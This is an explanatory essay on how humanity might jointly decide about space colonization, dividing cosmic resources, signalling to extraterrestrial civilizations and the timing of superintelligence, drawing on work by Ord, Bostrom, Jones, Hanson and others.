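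In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Émile Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would change their bodies, minds and beliefs until they had little in common. They would live too far apart for a shared government to keep the peace, and threats of retaliation would not reliably deter attacks. Each colony would then have reason to attack first, out of fear that its neighbors might. Torres concludes that people should delay colonizing space for as long as possible.

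The usual reply is that staying on one planet is dangerous too. Ord compares a civilization spread across many stars to a species, which can survive the death of any one organism. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb also appeals to the risk of extinction to answer the objection that settlers would spoil Mars for science.

This reply works well for supernovas and asteroid impacts, but less well for war or a hostile AI that can build its own probes. Ord himself expects that ideological conflict or war in one galaxy could spread to others as long as they remain in contact. Insurance against local disasters also requires only a few self-sufficient settlements, which people could build without claiming billions of galaxies.

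Torres's argument is weaker if probes travel directly, because colonies only a step or two from home may stay similar enough to trust one another. The guards that Forethought wants to put on every probe would also help. But both remedies require somebody to fix the values or rules of all future colonies before departure, and a mistake at that point could become permanent. Even people who expect expansion to go well therefore have a reason to delay the first launch, and by Ord's figures, waiting a few centuries would put almost none of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

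### Rules for dividing what the settlers reach

William MacAskill thinks that if nobody decides otherwise, the rule will be "seizers keepers". In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he worries that one country or company could use a temporary lead in technology to take the solar system's resources. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured that energy could outgrow everybody else without fighting a war. He thinks settlement may begin only a few years after decision-makers realize it is near.

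Goldstein and Salib are less worried about first comers. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource. If they hoard it, they encourage others to invent a substitute. A democracy can also break up a company that becomes too powerful.

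The comparison with Standard Oil is reassuring only if somebody remains more powerful than the owner. The American government could break up Standard Oil because the government was much more powerful. A company that owned most of the Sun's output would have more energy than every government on Earth combined. Nothing can replace energy, although inventions can help people use it more efficiently.

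Trade may also do little to correct a bad division between parties like Forethought's Annie and Bob, who worship different gods and both always want more. Goldstein and Salib answer that such parties can still gain by specializing. If one worked on propulsion and the other on computing, for example, both would get more out of what they own. This seems right, but specializing helps a party with a small claim more than it helps one with nothing to develop.

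They also criticize the alternatives. People have little incentive to put a commonly owned resource to good use. If everyone on Earth owned a tiny equal share of a galaxy, anyone who wanted to use it might have to negotiate with many owners, any of whom could hold out for more money. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, individual, medium-sized claims, even if the first to arrive get them.

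The objection to small shares is hard to reconcile with their prediction that AI will make contracts much cheaper. Owners of tiny shares could then combine them easily. If the Coase theorem applied, giving resources to first comers would be no more efficient than dividing them into small shares, though the choice of rule would still greatly affect who becomes rich.

Dividing resources equally requires deciding who counts. Forethought asks about future generations, past generations, digital people, and people who don't care about owning distant stars. If digital people counted and their makers could copy them freely, a party could enlarge its claim by making more of them. A cutoff date would prevent that but also leave out everyone born later.

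Common ownership removes the need to list owners, but somebody still has to decide what to do with each galaxy. Forethought asks what fraction of resources people should govern collectively, by what process, and whether they should leave some star systems as nature reserves. Everybody has to agree more often if people govern a larger fraction collectively.

The remaining option is to postpone the division. Forethought suggests that any new space treaty could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership claims there, conditional on international agreement. A limit could also take effect automatically, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now, because few of the relevant people expect settlement soon. It would also fill a gap, since it is unclear which private uses of space the Outer Space Treaty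 forbids. Even so, he thinks the world probably won't delay. Goldstein and Salib worry that a pause long enough for a "long reflection" on humanity's values might require illiberal bans on space settlement.

A delay can also favor one side. If a treaty delays only travel to other stars, one party may use the time to capture most of the Sun's energy, after which it can ignore the treaty.

### One rule for everybody

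Suppose three parties each follow the rule they prefer for expanding into space. One favors first come, first served, another favors equal shares, and the third favors waiting. The first party launches probes, which take the galaxies the second had set aside for everybody, before the third has left. The result is first come, first served, although only one party wanted it. Any other rule has an effect only if it binds the party most eager to go.

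The parties could try dividing the galaxies in advance and letting each apply its own rule to its share, so that a party that wants to wait could leave its galaxies empty. But they would first have to agree on how much each gets, which the rules were meant to settle. The division also wouldn't satisfy someone like Torres, who fears wars between colonies, wherever they start.

Each party will tend to favor the rule that suits its position. The party with the best rockets gains from first come, first served, while one with many people and few rockets gains from equal shares, so neither will find the other's arguments very convincing. But they can also bargain over when and how to expand. For example, they could wait 200 years, let whoever reaches a galaxy keep a tenth of it, and divide the rest equally. By Ord's figures, the wait would put one in 25 million of the reachable galaxies out of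 reach, so a party that wants to fill the universe would lose little by accepting it in return for a larger share. Parties who care mainly about people alive today would want something else, perhaps faster progress in medicine.

They would have to strike this bargain before anyone could safely ignore it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four years of construction, so a party that waits until the swarm is easy to see may have very little time left to object.

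## How to deal with other civilizations

Settlers may find that their destination is already inhabited, and people who stay at home may hear from another civilization first. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so these situations may never arise. If they do, people will have to decide whether to signal to other civilizations, whether and how to answer a signal, how to treat life weaker than ours, and how to behave toward a civilization much stronger than ours. One party with a transmitter can commit everyone else to a signal or an answer. The first party to reach weaker life may decide for everyone how it is treated. One party's behavior toward a stronger civilization commits everyone else only if that civilization holds all of humanity responsible for it.

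### Sending a signal

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means sending deliberate signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Martin Ryle, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages, according to Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017). People have sent about a dozen more anyway. Bilder's *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* describes one sent to a star only 12.4 light-years away.

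Opponents of sending messages into space fear that one will reach a far more powerful civilization. Humans have had radio for about a century, so almost anyone able to hear us has probably had it for longer. The writer Steven Johnson, whom Centauri Dreams discusses, points out that in a universe almost 14 billion years old, a civilization whose history ran only a tenth of a percent ahead of ours would have had radio for 14 million years. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared such a meeting to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for the people already there. In 2015, 28 scientists called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message.

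Supporters of transmitting hope to learn from an older civilization, and think the discovery alone would be very valuable. Some add that advanced civilizations may no longer use radio much, so the younger side has to transmit first. The comparison with Columbus also assumes that the stronger side can travel. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) argues that if travel between stars is too difficult, the two sides can only exchange messages, and the other civilization would have little to gain by harming us. However, Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that an advanced civilization could travel even between galaxies.

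### Has Earth already given itself away?

A common reply to the opponents is that our television and radar signals have been leaking into space for decades, so silence now is pointless. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away a listener with one square kilometer of antennas could detect various transmissions. The distance grows with the square root of the transmitter's power and shrinks with the square root of its bandwidth, the range of frequencies that carry the power. A message that carries a lot of information needs a wide band, which makes it harder to detect.

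| Transmission | Approximate range in light-years |
|---|---|
| All mobile phones and broadband television | 0.03 |
| Lone Signal, a messaging project | 1.5 |
| Arecibo, wide band | 4.5 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 |
| Evpatoria radio telescope in Crimea, narrow band | 20,000 |
| United States Air Force radar, narrow band | 60,000 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 200,000 |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that the messages sent so far are much harder to detect than Earth's ordinary radio leakage, and so add little to whatever risk exists. That seems right, but it doesn't show that we have already revealed ourselves. The astronomer Frank Drake estimated that the galaxy has about 10,000 civilizations, which would put the nearest one roughly 2,500 light-years away. Our television signals would be too weak to detect at that distance. Our radar beams would be strong enough,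 but each covers only a small part of the sky, and the oldest have traveled less than 100 light-years.

Earth's atmosphere is more likely than its radio leakage to reveal that there is life here. Oxygen has been building up in the atmosphere for about 2.4 billion years, and distant astronomers could have noticed it long ago. But oxygen suggests only life, not a civilization with radio technology. Any inhabitants of another star system could learn of our technology from a sustained, powerful beam aimed at their star. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) treats leakage as an additional risk alongside deliberate messaging (METI), not as a justification for it.

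The leakage argument also weakens the case for sending messages. If everyone nearby already knows about us, a message will hardly improve our chances of contact. Supporters answer that others may be waiting for a sign that we want to talk. But a message that can change how a friendly civilization acts might also change how a hostile one does.

### Why the same estimates can support opposite answers

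Haqq-Misra and colleagues write the value of sending messages roughly as

*pM* + *B* − *C*,

where *p* is the probability that somebody detects them, *M* is the average value of the response to humanity (with harms counted as negative), *B* is the value of side benefits such as education, and *C* is the cost. The first term drops out if civilizations die too soon for an exchange. Nobody knows *p*, or even whether *M* is positive.

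As in the earlier example of the nearby star, better estimates might not bring agreement. Suppose all parties' advisers agree that 99% of the civilizations that respond would help us and 1% would destroy us. A party that considers extinction 50 times as bad as helpful contact is good gets

*M* = 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49,

and wants to transmit. A party that counts all the future generations who would never live might consider extinction a million times as bad. It gets about −9,999 and wants silence. A third party cares only about people alive today. If the nearest listener is 2,500 light-years away, no response can arrive for 5,000 years, so this party might transmit simply because it enjoys the project.

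In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) claimed to prove that nobody can determine whether contact would help or harm us before we find another civilization. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell for every computer program whether it will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. The proof fails because Haqq-Misra shows only that a solution to the halting problem would answer the question about contact. Such a solution would also answer many easy questions that we can already answer without it.

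The informal version of the claim is more plausible, since we have no other civilizations to study. Haqq-Misra infers that a ban on METI can't be justified as a pause for learning, because there is nothing to learn until a search succeeds. But people could also use a pause to agree on who decides whether to send messages, or to settle enough places that no single attack would kill everyone.

He describes three policies. People could assume that contact is harmful and stay silent, assume that it is beneficial and begin transmitting when the cost is acceptable, or take no position. His version of taking no position lets private sponsors transmit at their own expense until somebody finds a civilization, and then suspends all transmissions. This isn't very neutral, because it favors those who want to transmit over those who want silence. It also doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse.

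### Answering a call

A reply can reveal less than an unprompted message. If another civilization addressed its signal to Earth, it probably knows about us already. If we overheard a signal meant for someone else, a reply would give us away just as an unprompted message would. The signal might also contain evidence about its senders, though a hostile civilization would have reason to sound friendly.

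Astronomers have written voluntary protocols for replying to a signal from another civilization, and researchers have asked the British public about replying. But in *Who Speaks for Humanity?*, Crawford (2021) expects governments to ignore the protocols if a real signal arrives, as each tries to gain an advantage. He thinks this could lead to conflict on Earth. Someone might even reply early to make sure their message arrives first.

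Pressure to reply quickly would come from other parties, since the conversation itself would give little reason to hurry. If the senders live 100 light-years away, a reply and their answer to it would take 200 years, so ten years of discussion beforehand would lengthen the wait by only 5%.

### Weaker civilizations and simple life

The first life people find beyond Earth may be microbes on Mars or on a moon of Jupiter or Saturn. Crawford lists decisions they would then face, including whether to take samples, bring any back to Earth, or let astronauts visit. Even before finding life, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to treat a place as lifeless.

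The people running a single careless mission could make the decision for everyone by letting microbes from Earth spread on Mars. Nobody may be able to remove the microbes, and scientists would lose the chance to study any Martian life undisturbed.

The parties may also disagree about what they owe to microbes, which presumably feel nothing. One party could value them only for science, while another could value them for what their descendants might become. Crawford cites an ethic that aims to protect and expand "the richness and diversity of life" by preserving life where it exists and carrying it to worlds that have none. The latter, known as *directed panspermia*, conflicts with current rules on contaminating other planets. People who think a living planet is better than a dead one would welcome it, but those who expect billions of years of animal suffering to follow would be horrified.

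A weaker civilization would have its own claim to its planet. If human parties divided the galaxy among themselves, they might give one of them an inhabited planet without the inhabitants' knowledge. Contact could harm the inhabitants, since contact with technological societies has often destroyed stone-age societies on Earth. But leaving them alone could be cruel if they were dying of a disease that visitors could cure. The owner of that share of the galaxy could decide whether to make contact without consulting anyone, so other parties who care about the inhabitants would want a common rule before anyone arrived.

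### A model of fast-expanding civilizations

We can say little about how other civilizations would behave, but *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when we might meet them. It models *grabby* civilizations, which spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep those regions until another grabby civilization displaces them. No civilization like ours can arise inside such a region and see an empty sky.

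The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Many biologists and astronomers think that intelligent life requires several *hard steps*, evolutionary advances that would each take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so we should expect most civilizations to arise in the distant future. But if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises under an empty sky has to arise early.

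One of the model's three parameters is the *power*, which determines how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from Earth's history. If the hard steps all happen to finish within Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, they should be spaced roughly evenly. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 hard steps, while the 1.1 billion years that remain suggest 3.9. After considering several corrections, they use a power of 6 as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

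A second parameter, the *constant*, sets the overall date at which such civilizations appear. Its value comes from assuming that humanity might become grabby within about ten million years and that today is therefore a typical starting date.

Because we see no grabby civilizations in the sky, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. If they spread slowly, we should see their huge regions from far away. Civilizations that spread almost as fast as light arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time for anyone to see them coming.

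With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They could meet one sooner, because in one scenario, with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, about 1% of new grabby civilizations meet another within 19 million years.

Critics dispute several of the inputs. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the shared history of life and Earth's surface to argue that human-like life may be more predictable than the hard-steps model implies. If so, our early arrival might need no special explanation, although civilizations could also be more common. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that machines might expand without much changing how a galaxy looks. Hanson and colleagues concede that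 the empty sky would then be no evidence of how fast civilizations expand, and suggest searching for faint circular borders instead. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the model in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, but notes that searches of distant galaxies could test it.

The estimate also relies heavily on a single observation, the date when humanity appeared. If humanity is unusual or has no chance of becoming grabby, the constant could be badly wrong. The model is a reason to take a distant meeting seriously, but its dates are too uncertain to plan around.

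### Deciding now for a meeting in the far future

If the model is right, there may be nobody nearby to receive our messages. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one, and expect one to be active today only if there are more than 10 million. Such high ratios would mean that hardly any civilization goes on to expand, which would make it unlikely that ours will. Someone who is optimistic about humanity's expansion should therefore expect METI to have little effect, good or bad.

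We lose more by waiting if other civilizations are expanding too. Suppose everyone expands at half the speed of light and we meet other civilizations on all sides in a billion years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, our region would then have a radius of 500 million light-years. If we started 1,000 years later, the border would be 250 light-years closer to home, and we would lose about 1.5 millionths of the volume. That is about seven times the proportion lost in Ord's calculation, but still tiny. Another civilization would also settle the galaxies we lost, which matters to anyone who values alien lives as well as human ones.

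Deciding how settlers at the frontier should treat other civilizations is harder. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. The party with the fastest probes would probably make first contact, and its conduct could start a war that reaches everyone behind it. The parties could agree on rules before departure, such as a ban on attacking first, but people today know nothing about the civilizations they might meet. Settlers near the frontier would know far more, though leaving the decision to them would let one colony decide for all the others.

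Agreement might be fairly easy because many parties won't care about an event 200 million years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.001% a year, it has practically no weight. Parties that do care could offer the others something they want sooner, perhaps a larger share of nearby stars, in return for accepting a rule about the frontier.

### Deferring to stronger civilizations

A much stronger civilization might already have rules that it expects newcomers to follow. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a *cosmic host*, one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These beings needn't live near us. The universe may be infinite and contain many advanced civilizations, we may live in someone's computer simulation, or there may be a god. Bostrom thinks such beings could share norms, either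 because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they cooperate. Some might cooperate without contact, by predicting one another's choices.

Bostrom offers practical and moral reasons to respect these norms. The host might treat us better if we do. As newcomers, we may also owe established residents some deference, and much wiser beings may know more about morality than we do. He concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and doesn't put human interests above everything else. He also tentatively suggests that the host would dislike delays that make us much less likely to ever build superintelligence.

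Bostrom admits that we don't know what the norms are, but suggests that a superintelligence could work them out better than we can. Until one does, each party may attribute its own values to the host. Religious parties might say that the host has already told us what it wants, since a god fits Bostrom's definition.

Even if we knew the host's norms, its power wouldn't make them right. A cruel host could give us a practical reason to obey but not a moral one. The comparison with a guest is also imperfect, because a guest chooses to enter and can usually leave. And if the host can't reach our region, we have a practical reason to obey only if it might reward or punish us elsewhere based on its predictions of what we do. That reasoning requires controversial assumptions about the host and about rational choice.

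These objections apply less to modest forms of deference. Cooperating with strangers and keeping some resources uncommitted until we know more would make sense with many possible hosts, and even with none. Each party could do some of this separately, with its own AI. But a host might judge each civilization as a whole, in which case one aggressive party could damage the reputation of all the others. If one party built a single dominant AI to serve its own idea of the host, the others would have no choice.

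### Who could speak for Earth?

Sending a radio message to other stars takes very little power. The Evpatoria transmitter uses about 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as forty electric kettles. A world with many AI-empowered parties could have thousands of stronger transmitters.

Johnson proposes global oversight of any decision that might cause human extinction. The usual objection, as Centauri Dreams notes, is that somebody will transmit to other civilizations anyway. Crawford thinks the lack of oversight is the problem, because no existing institution can legitimately decide for everyone beyond Earth. He quotes the writer Michael Michaud's warning that our descendants "will not be able to opt out" of the consequences.

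Crawford considers a world space agency that could approve or reject missions, but its authority would come from national governments, some of them undemocratic. He also considers giving the United Nations an elected assembly and putting its idle Trusteeship Council in charge of space, but the UN couldn't force powerful states to comply. He favors a federal world government that handles only the problems smaller governments can't. He accepts that people don't yet feel enough like one community to create it, and hopes that the study of life in the universe will help them see themselves that way.

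That hope may take a long time to come true, and transmitters already exist. A government able to find every hidden transmitter would also have alarming surveillance powers, and limiting its legal duties wouldn't necessarily limit how it used those powers. Distance is another obstacle because, as Crawford notes, a federation can expand only as far as communication allows. It might work across the solar system, but a colony 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for a reply from home.

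The parties might agree more easily on a body that can forbid transmissions than on one that can write them, because a body can postpone transmission without deciding what humanity believes or wants. If the parties later decided to transmit, they could send several messages expressing openly conflicting views. But listeners couldn't tell an approved message from an unapproved one, so no one could speak for Earth unless they could also stop everyone else from transmitting.

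## How fast technology should change

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the fallout killed many people (the exact number is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Most of them had no part in the decision to build or test the bomb. The benefits of a technology can spread too, as when a vaccine saves people in countries that did none of the research.

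Rivals also respond to one another's speed. If AI progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, the first company to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of ordinary progress, according to *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*. This possibility gives each company a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

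Communities can still decide some things separately. One could let its members take experimental drugs while another requires ten years of trials, and each would bear most of the consequences. But a community that refuses a technology still faces the risk its neighbors create by using it. A worldwide limit can also harm people who want to go faster. If a ban stops research that would have led to a cure, people who would gladly have accepted the risk lose the cure too.

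Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the best pace of technological change for everyone. Their answers depend heavily on what people value, which could lead the parties to disagree.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He made up these numbers to show how the trade-off works. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

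*δv* ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. A 1% risk therefore costs as much as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

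How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as before, despite a 33% total chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, when their consumption has risen by 57% and the total chance of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

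Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI brings 10% growth or unlimited consumption, and whether it also halves the death rate, which would extend life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
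|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then risking death now to avoid it later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result about consumption with a different model, in which the yearly risk rises toward a limit as the economy grows. If *γ* is above 1, people should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

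Rich and poor people should therefore accept different levels of risk for the same growth. If *γ* is 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. If the risk were 1%, the poorer person would choose to continue developing the technology, while the richer person would choose to stop.

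Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the tolerable risk. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too. These figures assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk.

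### When to launch superintelligence

Jones leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer if people wait, which Bostrom (2026) includes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He considers only the interests of existing people. In his model, they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure aging and give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never launching, launching now would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 they have now.

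But people can launch AI later. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people die who might have been saved. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch at once. People don't need to wait long if research is very fast, and they may gain too little by waiting if it is very slow.

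Small changes in the assumptions can drastically alter the results. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% of its value each year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who don't discount the future should launch immediately, while those who discount it by 3% a year should wait 142 years. Discounting makes the centuries of extra life count for much less, so they no longer justify such a large risk.

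In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that people want more than long lives. They also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament" alongside other views. Another commenter argued that a bad outcome could be worse than death, for example if powerful people aligned AI to themselves and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. This is a serious gap in the paper's calculation, which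 would count a 1,400-year life in servitude as a success. Better safety research might make that outcome more likely if it only made AI more obedient to its owners.

### Two parties who agree on every fact

Suppose two parties accept all of Bostrom's assumptions and differ only in age. The older party's members have 10 years left on average, and the younger party's members have 60. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

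*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The other two terms are a person's yearly chance of dying, *m* before a launch and *n* after a successful one. Let the risk start at 50% and fall by 10% a year, so that *r* is 0.1054, and let *n* be 1/1,400. For the older party *m* is 1/10, and its best date is about four months away. For the younger party *m* is 1/60, and its best date is 12.7 years away.

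| Launch date | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Older party's expected years of life | Younger party's expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 48% | 701 | 720 |
| 6 years | 27% | 569 | 936 |
| 12.7 years | 13% | 348 | 996 |

Only about 28% of the older party would survive until the younger party's preferred launch date. Launching on the older party's date would expose the younger party to a 48% risk of death, which waiting would have reduced to 13%. Neither side is mistaken, and no further research would lead them to prefer the same date.

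The two parties can't each launch on their own date, because a failed launch kills both. The older party decides the date if either can launch alone, and the younger party decides if both must consent. If the parties are equally large, launching after six years would give them more total years of life than launching on either party's preferred date, but the older party would still lose 132 expected years per person.

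Views about fairness don't settle the matter either. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life at seventy would give more weight to the young and favor a later date. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer mean poor health.

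Age doesn't determine how fast people want technology to change. Bostrom notes that grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Haggstrom, aged 58, writes in *Full Speed Ahead* that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

A third party might care only about whether humanity survives. Suppose that other dangers create a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. If we replace each person's risk of death in the formula with humanity's risk of extinction, the third party's best launch date is 38 years away, when the risk from launching has fallen below 1%. By then almost everyone in the older party would be dead. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021)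 similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity. He adds that spreading safety techniques might fail to reduce existential risk, since such people might respond by launching sooner.

The parties could agree to launch when tests show that the risk is low enough, instead of choosing a date in advance. This would let them respond to new evidence, but they would disagree about how low is enough. The older party would accept a 48% risk, the younger party 13%, and the third party only about 1%. Better medicine would help more. If it gave the older party 40 years to live instead of 10, that party's best launch date would move from four months away to 9.4 years away.

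### Slowing down can be dangerous too

In Jones's calculations, humanity is safe from extinction once it stops using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. They distinguish *state risk*, which comes from living with existing technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing new technology.

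Suppose that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases create a 0.1% chance of extinction every year until good defenses arrive in a century. The total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the defenses arrive in 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. If technology stops advancing, the defenses never arrive and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

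Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, for the same reason that *v* rises in Jones's model. The yearly risk may then rise as a society becomes powerful and fall once it is rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. In one numerical example, skipping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing a technology. If that risk is 1% whenever people do it, doing it sooner leaves the total unchanged. But haste may cause accidents. If working twice as fast halves the time needed but makes each year four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles. There may then be a safest speed that is neither zero nor unlimited. According to the latest version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed is above zero as long as any state risk remains. In the abstract of the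 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it "may easily be high".

This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weak one for speeding up AI. It applies when dangerous technologies and defenses advance together, and AI could easily move ahead of the defenses against it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger as their countries get richer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that governments may build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, which examines an earlier draft of the paper, finds some of the objections strong enough that the paper shouldn't change readers' views much.

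It may be better to speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer diseases could reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recommends faster science together with separate efforts to make it safe. Treating technologies differently also gives the parties more to bargain over. The older party in the example might accept a later launch of superintelligence in return for faster medical research. But this approach works only if people can tell in advance which research is dangerous, and the same discovery may help both doctors and attackers.

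### Inventions that force a common decision

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial, or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put the ball back. Nuclear bombs require materials that are hard to make. If anyone could have built one from common materials, and one person in a million were willing to use it, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 people willing to do so.

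Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance than it does now. He left open whether this is true. If it is, the parties would have to agree either not to invent the dangerous technology or to control its use everywhere.

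The usual objection is that the remedy could be worse than the danger. Stopping everyone who might build an easily made bomb could require watching everyone all the time, and a government able to do this could also find and crush all opposition. Suppose such surveillance cut the chance that civilization is destroyed from 10% to 2%, but had a 10% chance of causing permanent tyranny. The surveillance would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than about 80% as bad as destruction. The parties might accept all these probabilities and still disagree, because some would rather risk death than live under a dictator forever.

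Supporters of control could answer that a government needn't watch everyone if the dangerous technology requires something scarce, such as uranium or a huge computing center. This seems right, but only while that resource stays scarce. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that a pause on AI could last until dangerous systems run on consumer computers, when nobody could control them.

### Should anyone set the pace?

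Calculations of the best pace usually assume that somebody can choose it. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls society's ability to make a collective decision about AI "a big if". Bostrom agrees that nobody has full control, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move their work to secret programs or less cooperative countries. A government might exempt its military, so civilian research stops while weapons research continues. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI advances suddenly when it ends. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support one when it would help.

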